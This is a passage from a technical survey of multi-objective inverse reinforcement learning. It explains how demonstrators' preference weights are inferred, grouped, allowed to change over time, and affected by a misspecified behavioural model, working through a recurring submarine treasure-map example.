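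As a further check, they trained agents on the estimated weights and compared the agents with the users over seven days. In the first scenario, the agent scored 17 on comfort to the user's 18, but its cost was slightly lower. In the other two scenarios, the agent matched the money-saving user's comfort score of zero at a cost of 20.40 instead of 22.15, and it beat the mixed user on both objectives. The rules those two users followed were therefore not optimal for any pair of positive weights, so DWPI could at best find weights that approximately explained them.

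### Searching for the weights that reproduce the actions

A weight-conditioned policy already connects weights to actions, so an observer can search for the weights that make it act like the demonstrator, without training a second network. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, do this for a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. They train the policy on random weight vectors, freeze it and then find the w that minimises

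L(w) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; w)

where π is the policy's probability of the demonstrator's action aₜ in state sₜ. This is a maximum-likelihood estimate, like the maximum-entropy one, but the trained policy supplies the probabilities. Each evaluation takes one pass through the network for each action, and only five numbers need adjusting. Unlike DWPI, the method needs the individual states and actions, which can reveal the options that the demonstrator turned down.

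Hwang and colleagues run gradient descent from several starting points and average the results. On the treasure map with a nearly deterministic policy, a search from below would stop soon after x passed 1/6, and a search from above would stop soon after x fell below 1/5. Their average would lie between these bounds, where the best trip is to 112. But the likelihood of a neural network can have several peaks. If a third search got stuck at x = 0.6, the average would be about 0.32, where the best trip is to 116. Keeping only the result with the lowest loss would avoid this error.

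The robot has five objectives, which are saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. Human participants provided demonstrations and answered questions for five scenarios, such as finding an object quietly while a child sleeps. Hwang and colleagues compared the estimates with experts' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also showed people pairs of the resulting trajectories and asked which suited a scenario better:

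| Evidence about the user | Cosine similarity | Preferred trajectory matched the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two trajectories | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.614 | 60.0% |

The similarity of 0.707 from one demonstration may be no better than a guess. In several of the examples that the researchers gave ChatGPT, one objective has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. Equal weights on all five objectives also have a similarity of 0.707 to such a vector. If the experts' test weights were similar, the observer could have scored just as well by ignoring the demonstration and guessing equal weights. Demonstrations also produced the flattest weight estimates of all the methods, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to different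 weights producing the same trajectory. The match rate of 55.6% was also only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Inferring weights from a single score

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) uses a weight-conditioned policy when there is no demonstration. The agent receives only a scalar reward for its actions and has to infer which weights produced that reward.

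Their training algorithm, envelope Q-learning, resembles convex hull value iteration with a neural network in place of the stored sets. The network estimates a return vector Q(s, a, w) for each action. To update the estimate for w, an ordinary method looks only at continuations learned for the same w. The envelope update instead uses

r + γQ(s′, a′, w′)

and chooses both the next action a′ and the weights w′ to maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′). If the submarine discovers the trip to 112 while training with x = 0.25, the update can use that trip for x = 0.18 immediately. In a task with 64 possible endings, each optimal for some weights, the envelope method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding them, compared with 0.914 for the ordinary update.

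To infer hidden weights, Yang and colleagues freeze the policy and draw weight vectors from a bell-shaped distribution restricted to valid weights. The agent plays an episode with each vector, and a search moves the centre of the distribution towards those that earn higher scores. If the hidden treasure weight is 0.18, trips to 92, 112, 116 and 122 score 9.2, 9.5, 9.4 and 8.0, so the search should settle on weights that lead to 112. All weights that lead to 112 earn the same score, which leaves the same ambiguity as a perfect demonstration.

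The published tests used tasks in which only one objective mattered. In the 64-ending task, where the agent picks a fruit with six nutrients, the search gave the correct nutrient a weight of between 0.75 and 0.96 in each of the first five cases, after only 15 episodes. In five variants of Super Mario Bros., with 100 episodes each, the results were weaker:

| Objective that mattered | Estimated weight on it | Highest estimated weight |
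|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward, 0.53 |
| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive, 0.25 |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive, 0.35 |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins, 0.70 |
| Defeating enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins, 0.39 |

Yang and colleagues describe the estimates as well aligned with the true weights, but the largest estimated weight is on the correct objective in only three of the five variants. A wide weight region or a policy that plays poorly for some weights could explain the misses.

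If the agent can record its return vectors as well as its scores, it doesn't need this search. Each episode then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights. On the treasure map, a score of 9.5 for the trip to 112 and 9.4 for the trip to 116 would mean that

112w₁ − 13w₂ = 9.5

116w₁ − 14w₂ = 9.4

where w₁ is the weight on treasure and w₂ the weight on time. The only solution is w₁ = 0.18 and w₂ = 0.82. Two scored trips therefore determine the weights exactly, which perfect demonstrations of the trip to 112 cannot do.

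## Several demonstrators, and weights that change

The methods so far assume that one weight vector explains the whole record. That assumption fails if the record combines behaviour from several demonstrators, or if one demonstrator's weights changed during the recording.

Suppose two submarine pilots share a logbook. One always sails to the treasure worth 34, so this pilot's weight on treasure, x, is between 0.057 and 0.077. The other always sails to the treasure worth 122, so this pilot's x is between 0.333 and 0.5. If they make equal numbers of trips, the average return is 78 units in 10 steps. Neither pilot ever gets that return, and neither would choose it, because a direct trip to the treasure worth 78 takes only 7 steps.

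A single fitted weight describes neither pilot. The total violation is smallest at x = 1/9, where the best trips are to 78 and 86. The Bayesian estimate with an inverse temperature of β = 5 peaks at 0.106, where the best trip is to 78. If the pilot picks one of the ten efficient trips in a single decision, the maximum-entropy fit needs weights of about −0.035 on treasure and −0.24 on time to match the average. A pilot with these weights dislikes treasure, enjoys delay and sails most often to 1 and 124. Only 23% of that pilot's trips go to the two treasures in the logbook.

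If the log records who made each trip, an analyst can fit each pilot's weights separately, using any of the earlier methods. Otherwise the program has to infer which trips to group together as well as the weights.

### Sorting trajectories into groups

A mixture model assumes that there are K groups of demonstrators, and that group k has its own weight vector w_k and produces a share p_k of the trajectories. Expectation–maximisation (EM), the usual fitting method, alternates between two steps:

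1. For each trajectory τᵢ, calculate the probability that it came from group k, which is gᵢₖ = p_k P(τᵢ | w_k) / Σⱼ pⱼ P(τᵢ | wⱼ).
2. Refit each group's weights, counting trajectory i as a fraction gᵢₖ of a trajectory, and set p_k to the average of gᵢₖ.

Any of the earlier probabilistic models can supply P(τ | w). In the shared logbook, suppose the program starts with equal shares, β = 5 and guesses of 0.10 and 0.20 for the two values of x. Both guesses are wrong, but a trip to 122 is more than 20 million times as likely under the second as under the first, and a trip to 34 is more likely under the first by an even larger factor. Step 1 therefore separates the trips almost perfectly, and step 2 gives x = 0.066 and x = 0.397, both in the correct regions. The starting guesses must differ. If both groups start with the same weights, step 1 splits every trip in the same proportions and step 2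 gives both groups the same new weights, so they never separate.

Pilots with similar weights are harder to tell apart. If the trips are split evenly between 112 and 116, two groups with β = 5 fit hardly any better than a single pilot with x = 0.2 who is indifferent between those destinations. Names in the logbook would distinguish the two explanations. If one pilot made ten trips to 112 and another made ten to 116, separate weights would make the record about 400 times as likely as a shared weight.

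*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) traces the use of EM for this purpose to Babes and colleagues (2011). Later researchers used it to group students by learning behaviour, but most methods of this kind handle only discrete states. In *Estimation of Different Reward Functions Latent in Trajectory Data*, Saito and Arai (2024) applied EM to the movements of people around airport gates.

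The number of groups is often unknown, but a Dirichlet process can infer it from the data. Choi and Kim added one to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2012. In a common version, the Chinese restaurant process, a trajectory joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size times how well the group's weights explain the trajectory. It starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant times how well weights drawn from the prior would explain it on average. If a group already holds ten trips to 112, with x = 0.185, and the constant is 1, a trip to 116 would join this group with a probability of 97%, while a trip to 34 would almost certainly start a new one. The process therefore separates clearly different pilots but tends to merge similar ones.

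### Learning objectives or constraints along with the weights

Demonstrators with different weights may still share objectives or rules. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, which adds a search for forbidden cells to a maximum-entropy mixture. After each weight update, MOCI looks at the cells that no demonstrator visited and forbids the one whose exclusion most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. It repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold.

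With the weights held fixed, forbidding an unvisited cell can never lower the likelihood, because it removes alternatives without removing any recorded trajectory. The search therefore relies on the threshold alone to distinguish forbidden cells from unpopular ones. In the shared logbook, with the two fitted weights and β = 5, forbidding the cell with the treasure worth 58 raises the average log-likelihood per trip by 0.09. At a threshold of 0.05, which the paper uses in one of its tests, the search would forbid the cells with treasures worth 58, 1 and 124, in that order, although both pilots were free to enter them.

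The same problem appears in the paper's main example, a 6-by-6 grid where one simulated expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten unlabelled trajectories per expert, MOCI identified each expert's main preference and correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also wrongly inferred that several harmless cells neither expert had visited were forbidden.

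On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Allowing for several types explains little of this advantage. Over 50 repetitions, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, and adding the second group made each trajectory only about 3% more likely.

Other methods learn the objectives too. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains one network to produce reward features that all groups share, and a small network for each group to turn these features into a reward. In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a reward vector for each expert and penalise differences between the vectors, so that the experts differ mainly in their preferences. Another network predicts the preferences behind unlabelled demonstrations.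 They report that the method is competitive when labels are few and noisy, and approaches expert performance when every demonstration is labelled. These results concern behaviour rather than the accuracy of the weights.

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is given the names of the values that matter in a domain. From comparisons and demonstrations, it learns a reward for each value and a weight vector for each agent. The paper tests the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's. The values were correlated in the route simulation, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choice of it reveals little about whether speed or cost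 matters more to them.

| Work | Given | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* | Objectives, number of groups | Weights and share of each group, forbidden cells |
| *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Features of each state | Shared reward features, number of groups, reward of each group |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference labels for some or all demonstrations | Reward vector of each expert, missing labels |
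| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Names of the values | Reward for each value, weights of each agent |

Weights are harder to interpret when the program also learns the objectives. Suppose it replaces the time objective with "a tenth of the treasure, minus the steps". A pilot with weights of 0.2 on treasure and 0.8 on time would then have weights of 0.13 and 0.87, with no change in behaviour. The same substitution is possible for every pilot whose weight on treasure is above 1/11, so more demonstrations from such pilots would not reveal which pair of objectives is right. Something else, such as separate comparisons for each value, has to fix what each objective means.

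### Weights that change over time

A demonstrator's priorities can also change, either between episodes or within one. The simplest model divides the record into time windows and gives each window its own weight vector:

total value = w₁·(rewards in window 1) + w₂·(rewards in window 2) + …

With k objectives and N windows, the analyst must estimate N(k − 1) numbers instead of k − 1. This extra freedom can make mistakes look like preferences. For example, no single weight fits the earlier trip in which the pilot wastes two steps just above the treasure worth 112. But the fit is perfect if the analyst starts a new window just before the last move and judges each move as if the current weights would last. That fit would imply that the pilot did not care about time for the first 14 moves and then became impatient.

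*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward that may vary over time is ambiguous at every time step. It addresses this by either preferring explanations in which the reward switches only a few times, or building the reward at every time step from the same small set of features.

A smoothness prior also limits this freedom. It typically penalises the squared difference between the weights in neighbouring windows, which favours gradual drift. If a pilot's x rises from 0.066 to 0.397, the penalty for one jump is ten times the total penalty for ten equal steps. This suits a pilot who slowly gets tired, but it is misleading for one who suddenly receives new orders, because the drift passes through weights that lead to treasures the pilot never visited.

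Switching is the natural model for a radar that alternates between several tasks, each with its own reward. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) models such a radar as a mixture of demonstrators and fits the mixture with EM. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead lets the weights on known features vary continuously, and applies its model to mice both in a maze and moving freely. The step that recovers the weights is practical only in discrete environments, so the paper checks the inferred rewards there.

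### Two studies of human reaching

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested time windows on recordings of people pointing at a vertical bar. Participants were seated and moved only the shoulder and elbow, starting from five postures. The researchers assumed seven known costs, including energy, joint acceleration, joint torque and changes in torque. Their algorithm predicts a movement from the current weights, then adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable relative to the prediction. It accepts a change only if the next prediction is closer to the recorded angles and velocities.

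For each posture, they fitted the weights to ten of one person's trials, then tested them on that person's other ten trials and on 20 trials by a second person. These are the average errors in the predicted joint angles, in degrees:

| Windows | Weights per posture | Training trials | Same person, new trials | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
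| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The improvement from one window to six carries over to new trials and to another person, so the extra weights do more than fit noise. Going from six to eight helps on the first person's trials but not on the second person's. The gain depends on the posture. In the fourth posture, the error on new trials was 3.0 degrees with one window, 3.3 with six and 2.8 with eight. With only one person in each role, the results are weak evidence about people in general.

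The follow-up by Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers 15 people and uses one window for every two recorded time points. This gives 3.5 weights per time point, but the arm has only two joint angles at each point. The error averaged 9.6 degrees with separate weights for each person and posture, and 15.4 degrees with fixed weights that other researchers had estimated from the same data in 2011.

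Part of the improvement may come from the change of algorithm rather than from the windows. The older weights came from a different algorithm, and the new study did not run its own algorithm with a single window, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In the earlier study, that algorithm had errors of only 10 to 12 degrees with one window, though for just two people.

Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted one set of time-varying weights to all the people and postures together, and report a 27% reduction in error. That figure appears to come from a copying mistake, because the overall averages printed for this case are identical to the results for the fifth posture in the first comparison. Averaging the five postures gives an error of about 12.5 degrees, a reduction of roughly 20%. Fitting separate weights for each person, shared across postures, also gives an average error of 12.5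 degrees. Letting the weights vary between people therefore barely changed the error, while letting them vary between postures as well reduced it to 9.6 degrees.

### When extra windows stand in for a missing objective

In both studies, joint acceleration had the largest weight, especially at the start and end of the movement. Mehrdad and colleagues interpret this as a shifting trade-off between effort, accuracy and smoothness. A constant preference for something outside the list of costs could also produce the same pattern.

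Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is one such candidate. Consider a movement along a line from 0 to 1 that lasts one unit of time and starts and ends with no speed or acceleration. Someone who minimises total squared jerk, with a constant weight throughout, has this acceleration at time t:

60t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)

Now suppose that an analyst leaves jerk out and fits a time-varying weight c(t) on squared acceleration. In the best movement under this model, c(t) times the acceleration must follow a straight line over time. The model therefore reproduces the minimum-jerk movement exactly if

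c(t) = 1/(t(1 − t))

This weight is about five times as high 5% of the way through the movement as at the midpoint. The analyst would conclude that the person cares most about acceleration at the start and end, although their preferences never changed. A good fit with time-varying weights therefore cannot rule out that the participants were minimising jerk, though the calculation does not show that they were.

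Testing on further trials of the same task doesn't remove the problem, since the missing objective affects those trials too. Changing the task is more informative, for example by making the reach longer or putting a load in the hand. The difference between postures in the 2026 results may be a sign that a cost is missing, because we might expect a complete list of costs to need similar weights wherever the arm starts. Another check is to add a candidate cost and see whether the weights become steadier. For future work, Mehrdad and colleagues list tests that leave out individual costs.

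### Groups that act jointly

When several agents act together, the unknown weights can describe how much the group values each member's goals. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers a radar that tracks a group of drones to determine whether they are coordinating. The drones' objectives and the weights are both unknown, so the first step is to test whether any set of objectives could explain the behaviour.

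At time t, the radar uses settings aₜ and drone i responds with a manoeuvre mₜⁱ, both of which are lists of positive numbers. Snow and Krishnamurthy call the group coordinated if its choices are Pareto-optimal under the shared limit

aₜ·(mₜ¹ + mₜ² + …) ≤ 1

which caps how precisely the radar can measure the drones on average. Each drone's utility must be concave and increase with its manoeuvre. The test asks whether there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ for each drone such that, for every pair of times s and t,

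uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ aₜ·(mₛ − mₜ)

Here uₜ stands for the drone's utility at time t. A linear program can check all the conditions at once.

Suppose that a drone chooses (0.1, 0.2) when the settings are (1, 2), and (0.2, 0.1) when they are (2, 1). Each choice uses 0.5 of the shared limit, but the other manoeuvre would have used only 0.4. The first choice implies that the drone prefers (0.1, 0.2), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits and the test rejects coordination. If the test succeeds, the same numbers give a utility function that explains the data:

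U(m) = the smallest value, over all times t, of uₜ + λₜ aₜ·(m − mₜ)

The test is weaker than its name suggests, because the conditions for each drone involve only its own manoeuvres. Drones would also pass if they ignored one another and each followed a consistent utility within its own limit. If the group's weights on its members were fixed, the ratio between two drones' values of λₜ would stay constant over time. The test does not require this, so it accepts groups whose weights change at every step.

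For noisy measurements, Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest slack that makes the conditions hold and compare it with the amount that noise alone could require. This limits the probability of rejecting a coordinated group to a level the analyst chooses. In their simulation of three drones over ten time steps, the test continued to accept the coordinated group as the noise increased, but it also became more likely to accept an uncoordinated one. The uncoordinated drones moved at random, so the simulation did not include the harder case in which each drone consistently pursues its own goal.

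## When the demonstrator is not near-optimal or the noise model is wrong

Every method for inferring a demonstrator's weights assumes a behavioural model, which links those weights to the demonstrator's actions. If this model is wrong, or misspecified, the estimated weights can be wrong even when the objectives are right and the data are plentiful.

### Five behavioural models

| Model | Condition on the demonstrator | Methods that use it | Effect of a mistake |
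|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Every action is the best one for w | Convex hull value iteration in reverse; zero-gradient methods, for small changes only | May leave no weights that fit |
| Optimality up to a margin | Each trip falls short of the best by at most ε | Kim and colleagues; linear programs with slack | No effect within the margin |
| Softmax over optimal action values | P(a \| s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a; w)) | Ramachandran and Amir; Choi and Kim | Counts against w in proportion to its cost |
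| Softmax over trajectories | P(τ) ∝ exp(βw·f(τ)) | Ziebart and colleagues; Boularias and colleagues | The same, but the number of good routes also matters |
| Simulated errors | Mistakes resemble those in the training data | Lu and colleagues | Depends on the simulator |

Return matching can copy a demonstrator without any of these models. But an analyst who treats its final w as the demonstrator's preference assumes that the demonstrator was optimal for some w.

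The models differ mainly in which mistakes are plausible under them. A margin allows all shortfalls up to ε equally and rules out larger ones. Both softmax models make a mistake exponentially less likely as its shortfall grows, so large mistakes are almost impossible. A simulator can include small and large mistakes in any proportion, but someone has to choose that proportion.

### The cost of assuming β

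Suppose a pilot on the treasure map sails to the treasure worth 116 about 2.7 times as often as to the one worth 112, so that the log-odds are 1. With a weight of x on treasure, the trip to 116 is worth 5x − 1 more than the trip to 112. If the pilot chooses by softmax in a single decision, then

β(5x − 1) = 1, so x = 0.2 + 1/(5β)

With β = 10, the estimate is 0.22, which makes the best trip the one to 116. With β = 1, the estimate is 0.40, which makes the best trip the one to 122. Both combinations of β and estimate fit the two frequencies equally well.

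Trips to other treasures can separate them. A pilot with β = 1 and x = 0.40 would sail to 122 almost twice as often as to 116, while one with β = 10 and x = 0.22 would almost never sail there. A fit to all ten destinations uses this information, which limits the damage from a wrong β. These are the results for a pilot with x = 0.22, after 100 trips whose frequencies match the pilot's probabilities:

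| True β | Assumed β | Estimated x | 95% interval | Best trip under the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.21 – 0.23 | 116 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 – 0.27 | 116 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 – 0.18 | 112 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 – 0.23 | 116 |

Overestimating β is the worse mistake here. The analyst treats the noisy pilot's frequent short trips as deliberate, which pushes the estimate across the border at 0.20. The interval is also much too narrow.

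*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports experiments on learning from demonstrations, comparisons and other kinds of feedback, each with its own rationality parameter β. When the assumed β of 10 was far above the true value, the reward estimates were poor. Using the correct β mattered more in that case than when the assumed value was too low.

### Slips and systematic errors

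Random mistakes average out as the log grows only if the model describes them correctly. Suppose a pilot with x = 0.4 sails to the best treasure, 122, on 80% of trips and picks one of the ten efficient trips at random on the rest. In the log, 82% of trips go to 122 and 2% go to each of the other treasures. Fitting a softmax with β = 5 to this log gives an estimate of x = 0.27, for which the best trip is to 116. The fitted model predicts that only 4% of trips go to 122.

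The cause is the rare trip to the treasure worth 1. At x = 0.4 that trip loses 38.8 units of utility. Such a large loss is so improbable under the softmax model that the fit lowers x to reduce it. More data only increase the analyst's confidence in 0.27. Estimating β from the log doesn't help, because the average trip collects 114 units in 15.5 steps, which is worse on both counts than 116 units in 14 steps. Under the softmax model, only a pilot who likes delay would produce that average. A model in which a fifth of all trips are random gives an estimate of about 0.4.

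Systematic errors are harder to remove because they bias the estimate in the same direction every time. Suppose the pilot with x = 0.4 considers only treasures within nine steps of the start, and so always sails to 92. An observer who assumes exact optimality would infer an x between 0.143 and 0.167, and seeing a thousand more trips to 92 would not correct the estimate. An assistant acting on it would also sail to 92, which would leave the pilot with 7.2 fewer units of utility than the trip to 122.

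*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar case in a grid world, where a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is farther away than that. An observer who assumes a softmax with β = 10 concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one. The paper compared this default with the correct model for several kinds of irrational demonstrator, in random decision processes and in a driving simulation. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than irrationality did when the observer modelled it correctly.

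A wrong discount factor also causes systematic error. At γ = 0.97, a trip to 112 means that x is between 0.34 and 0.65, well above the undiscounted range.

The log used to infer the weights may not contain enough information to identify the behavioural model as well. If every trip goes to 92, a nine-step horizon with any x above 1/7 fits as well as unlimited foresight with x between 1/7 and 1/6. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions are always available to a program that learns the reward and the behavioural model together and prefers simple combinations of the two.

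Starting the demonstrator somewhere else is a better test. From the top right corner, the nine-step pilot can see the treasures worth 92 and 116 but not 124, so it heads for 116. A pilot with unlimited foresight would make that choice only if x were between 0.04 and 0.11. This contradicts the range inferred from the usual start, so some assumption must be wrong, but the test doesn't identify which one.

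### What the misspecification theorems establish

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors a behavioural model is robust to when the reward function is unrestricted. The observer assumes a model f, which turns a reward function into a policy, but the demonstrator follows a different model g. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) equals the observed policy. The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is guaranteed to be equivalent to the true reward.

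The answer depends on what counts as equivalent:

| Observer's model | Tolerated if R̂ must have the same optimal policies | Tolerated if R̂ must rank all policies the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β |

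None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments. The 2022 analysis classified two rewards only as equivalent or not, so it could not measure the size of the resulting errors.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in an inferred reward by its distance from the true reward, which is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if one is the negative of the other. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a bound below 0.5, a distance at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

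Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. An observer who assumes γ₁ can't detect an added reward of γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state. If the true discount factor is γ₂, one can rewrite this as

[γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the remainder is a real reward for reaching certain states. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the true reward even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal. Every true reward function has such a misleading counterpart.

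Small changes in the observed policy can be just as damaging to the inferred reward. If a reward R is close to zero, a softmax demonstrator acts almost at random under both R and −R, so the two policies are nearly identical even though the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not prevent this, because adding a large shaping term to both rewards makes them large without changing behaviour.

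Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion for rewards with a fixed set of parameters θ. They first proved a negative result for continuous actions. For any dataset, one can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state, but whose true parameters are far from the estimate. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because the construction changes its probabilities at exactly the recorded actions.

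Their positive result requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies

so a better behavioural model guarantees a smaller bound on the error. In their grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward. The same held for a bias that they derived from human demonstrations.

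But the constant c can be very small. It is about 0.018 for a pilot who makes a single softmax decision on the treasure map with β = 5, because behaviour hardly changes as x approaches 1. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the squared error in x is below 1.1, which is true of any two numbers between 0 and 1.

### What carries over when only the weights are unknown

Fixed objectives remove the worst failures. With no shaping terms allowed, a tiny error in the discount factor has a tiny effect on the treasure map. The border between the trips to 112 and 116 is at

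x = 1/(117 − 112/γ)

which gives 0.2000 for γ = 1, 0.2046 for γ = 0.999 and 0.651 for γ = 0.97. An error of 0.001 is harmless for most purposes, but one of 0.03 is not. An objective that is itself a kind of shaping, such as progress towards a fixed goal, could bring the original problem back.

Small errors in the action probabilities also matter less if β is known, because weights that sum to 1 can't all be close to zero. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds between 112 and 116 changes the estimate of x by 0.02/β, which is 0.002 at β = 10. But at β = 0.1 the pilot acts almost randomly and the change is 0.2, so the estimate is unstable again.

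Two of the favourable results in the table above fail when only the weights are unknown. Skalse and Abate state that any error a model tolerates for unrestricted rewards remains tolerable when only some rewards are allowed. However, their definition of tolerance also requires that some allowed reward reproduces the observed policy exactly. Their proof assumes that such a reward always exists, but it may not exist when only the weights are unknown, and this is why the two results fail.

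Requiring the weights to sum to 1 makes the inference sensitive to a wrong β. With an unrestricted reward, an observer who assumes half the true β infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies the same way. Weights with a fixed sum can't scale up like this, so the inferred x changes instead. The remedy is to fit weights with any positive total and rescale them afterwards, which amounts to estimating β from the log. This removes the bias but makes the fit unstable when the demonstrator is close to random.

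The other is the softmax model's tolerance of any demonstrator who takes the best action most often, such as the pilot who picks a random trip one time in five. An unrestricted softmax could give each destination its own reward and correctly rank 122 first, but the fit could adjust only x and ranked 116 first.

### Weights that outperform the demonstrator

Instead of modelling mistakes, an analyst can look for weights whose best policy is at least as good as the demonstration on every objective. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, by Kitaoka, develops this idea for recorded decisions in general. For a demonstration with return vector D, the loss is

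(best w·V over all options) − (best w·V over the options that match or beat D on every objective)

This is zero exactly when some optimal option for w matches or beats the demonstration throughout.

The pilot who reaches 112 in 15 steps instead of 13 shows how the loss differs from total violation. A direct trip to 112 and a 14-step trip to 116 are both better than this one. The loss is therefore zero for every x from 1/6 to 1/3, whereas total violation is smallest only at 1/5. If the pilot took 17 steps, the trip to 122 would also be better, and the range would extend to 1/2. A more wasteful demonstration constrains the weights less, which is reasonable.

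The method handles inefficient trips, but not efficient trips to the wrong treasure. If a pilot with x = 0.18 sails directly to 116 by mistake, no other trip is at least as good on both objectives. The loss is then the ordinary shortfall, which is zero only for x between 1/5 and 1/3, a range that excludes the true value of 0.18. Two efficient trips to different treasures can still force the estimate of x to be a compromise between them.

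The loss is also harder to minimise, because it is the difference between two convex functions and can have local minima that are not global. The simplest algorithm uses the descent method for the ordinary shortfall, but replaces the recorded returns with those of the best option that matches or beats them. Another alternates between choosing those options and refitting the weights.

Kitaoka proves a bound on how often the learned weights fail in a new situation. Suppose they give a unique best option that matches or beats the recorded action in all N observed situations. With probability at least 1 − q, the chance of failure in a new situation drawn from the same distribution is at most

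(2/N) · [k log₂(2eNκ²/k) + log₂(2/q)]

Here k is the number of objectives and κ is the largest number of different options the solver can return in one situation. With two objectives, ten options and q = 0.05, the bound is 70% after 100 maps and 8% after 1,000. The bound's dependence on N is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Kitaoka compared the new loss with the ordinary one on five kinds of planning problem, using three optimisation methods. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the new loss more often gave the smaller shortfall relative to the recorded actions, although most runs in a scheduling problem were ties. The gain was largest in a packing problem where the simulated agent's choices were damaged copies of optimal ones. There, with the simple descent method, the new loss found weights that outperformed every recorded action in 76% to 98% of runs, depending on the number of objectives,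 compared with at most 16% for the ordinary loss. The one comparison that favoured the ordinary loss was on the same problem with another optimisation method, where the new loss had 75 wins and 148 losses.

These scores measure the quality of the decisions, which the loss is designed to improve, but they are weak evidence of how accurate the weights are. Kitaoka proves that in one class of problems, equal weights bring the loss to zero whatever the agent did, so a zero loss in those problems is no evidence of what the agent wanted.

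### A missing objective

If the list of objectives leaves out one that influences the agent's behaviour, the estimated weights of the listed objectives that vary with it will include its influence. The example of the pilot who dislikes deep water shows how large this error can be.

Suppose this pilot subtracts 3 units of treasure for each step and 4 for each row of depth. The trip to 112 offers 20 more units than the trip to 92 but takes four more steps, three of them downwards. The pilot subtracts 12 units for the extra steps and 12 for the extra depth, and chooses 92 because the total of 24 exceeds the 20 gained. An analyst who knows only about treasure and time concludes that the pilot subtracts between 5 and 6 units per step, about twice the true value.

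The estimate predicts well on the same map, where longer trips tend to be deeper, so more trips from the same start would not expose the error. A map with all treasures at the same depth would expose it, because there the pilot accepts any detour that yields more than 3 units per step, while the estimate predicts that the pilot will refuse any that yields less than 5.

The analyst can therefore compare estimates from different situations, as in the studies of human reaching, and check whether adding the suspected objective makes them agree more closely. A missing objective that is unrelated to the others is less dangerous, because it mostly looks like noise and lowers the fitted β.

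### A utility that is not a weighted sum

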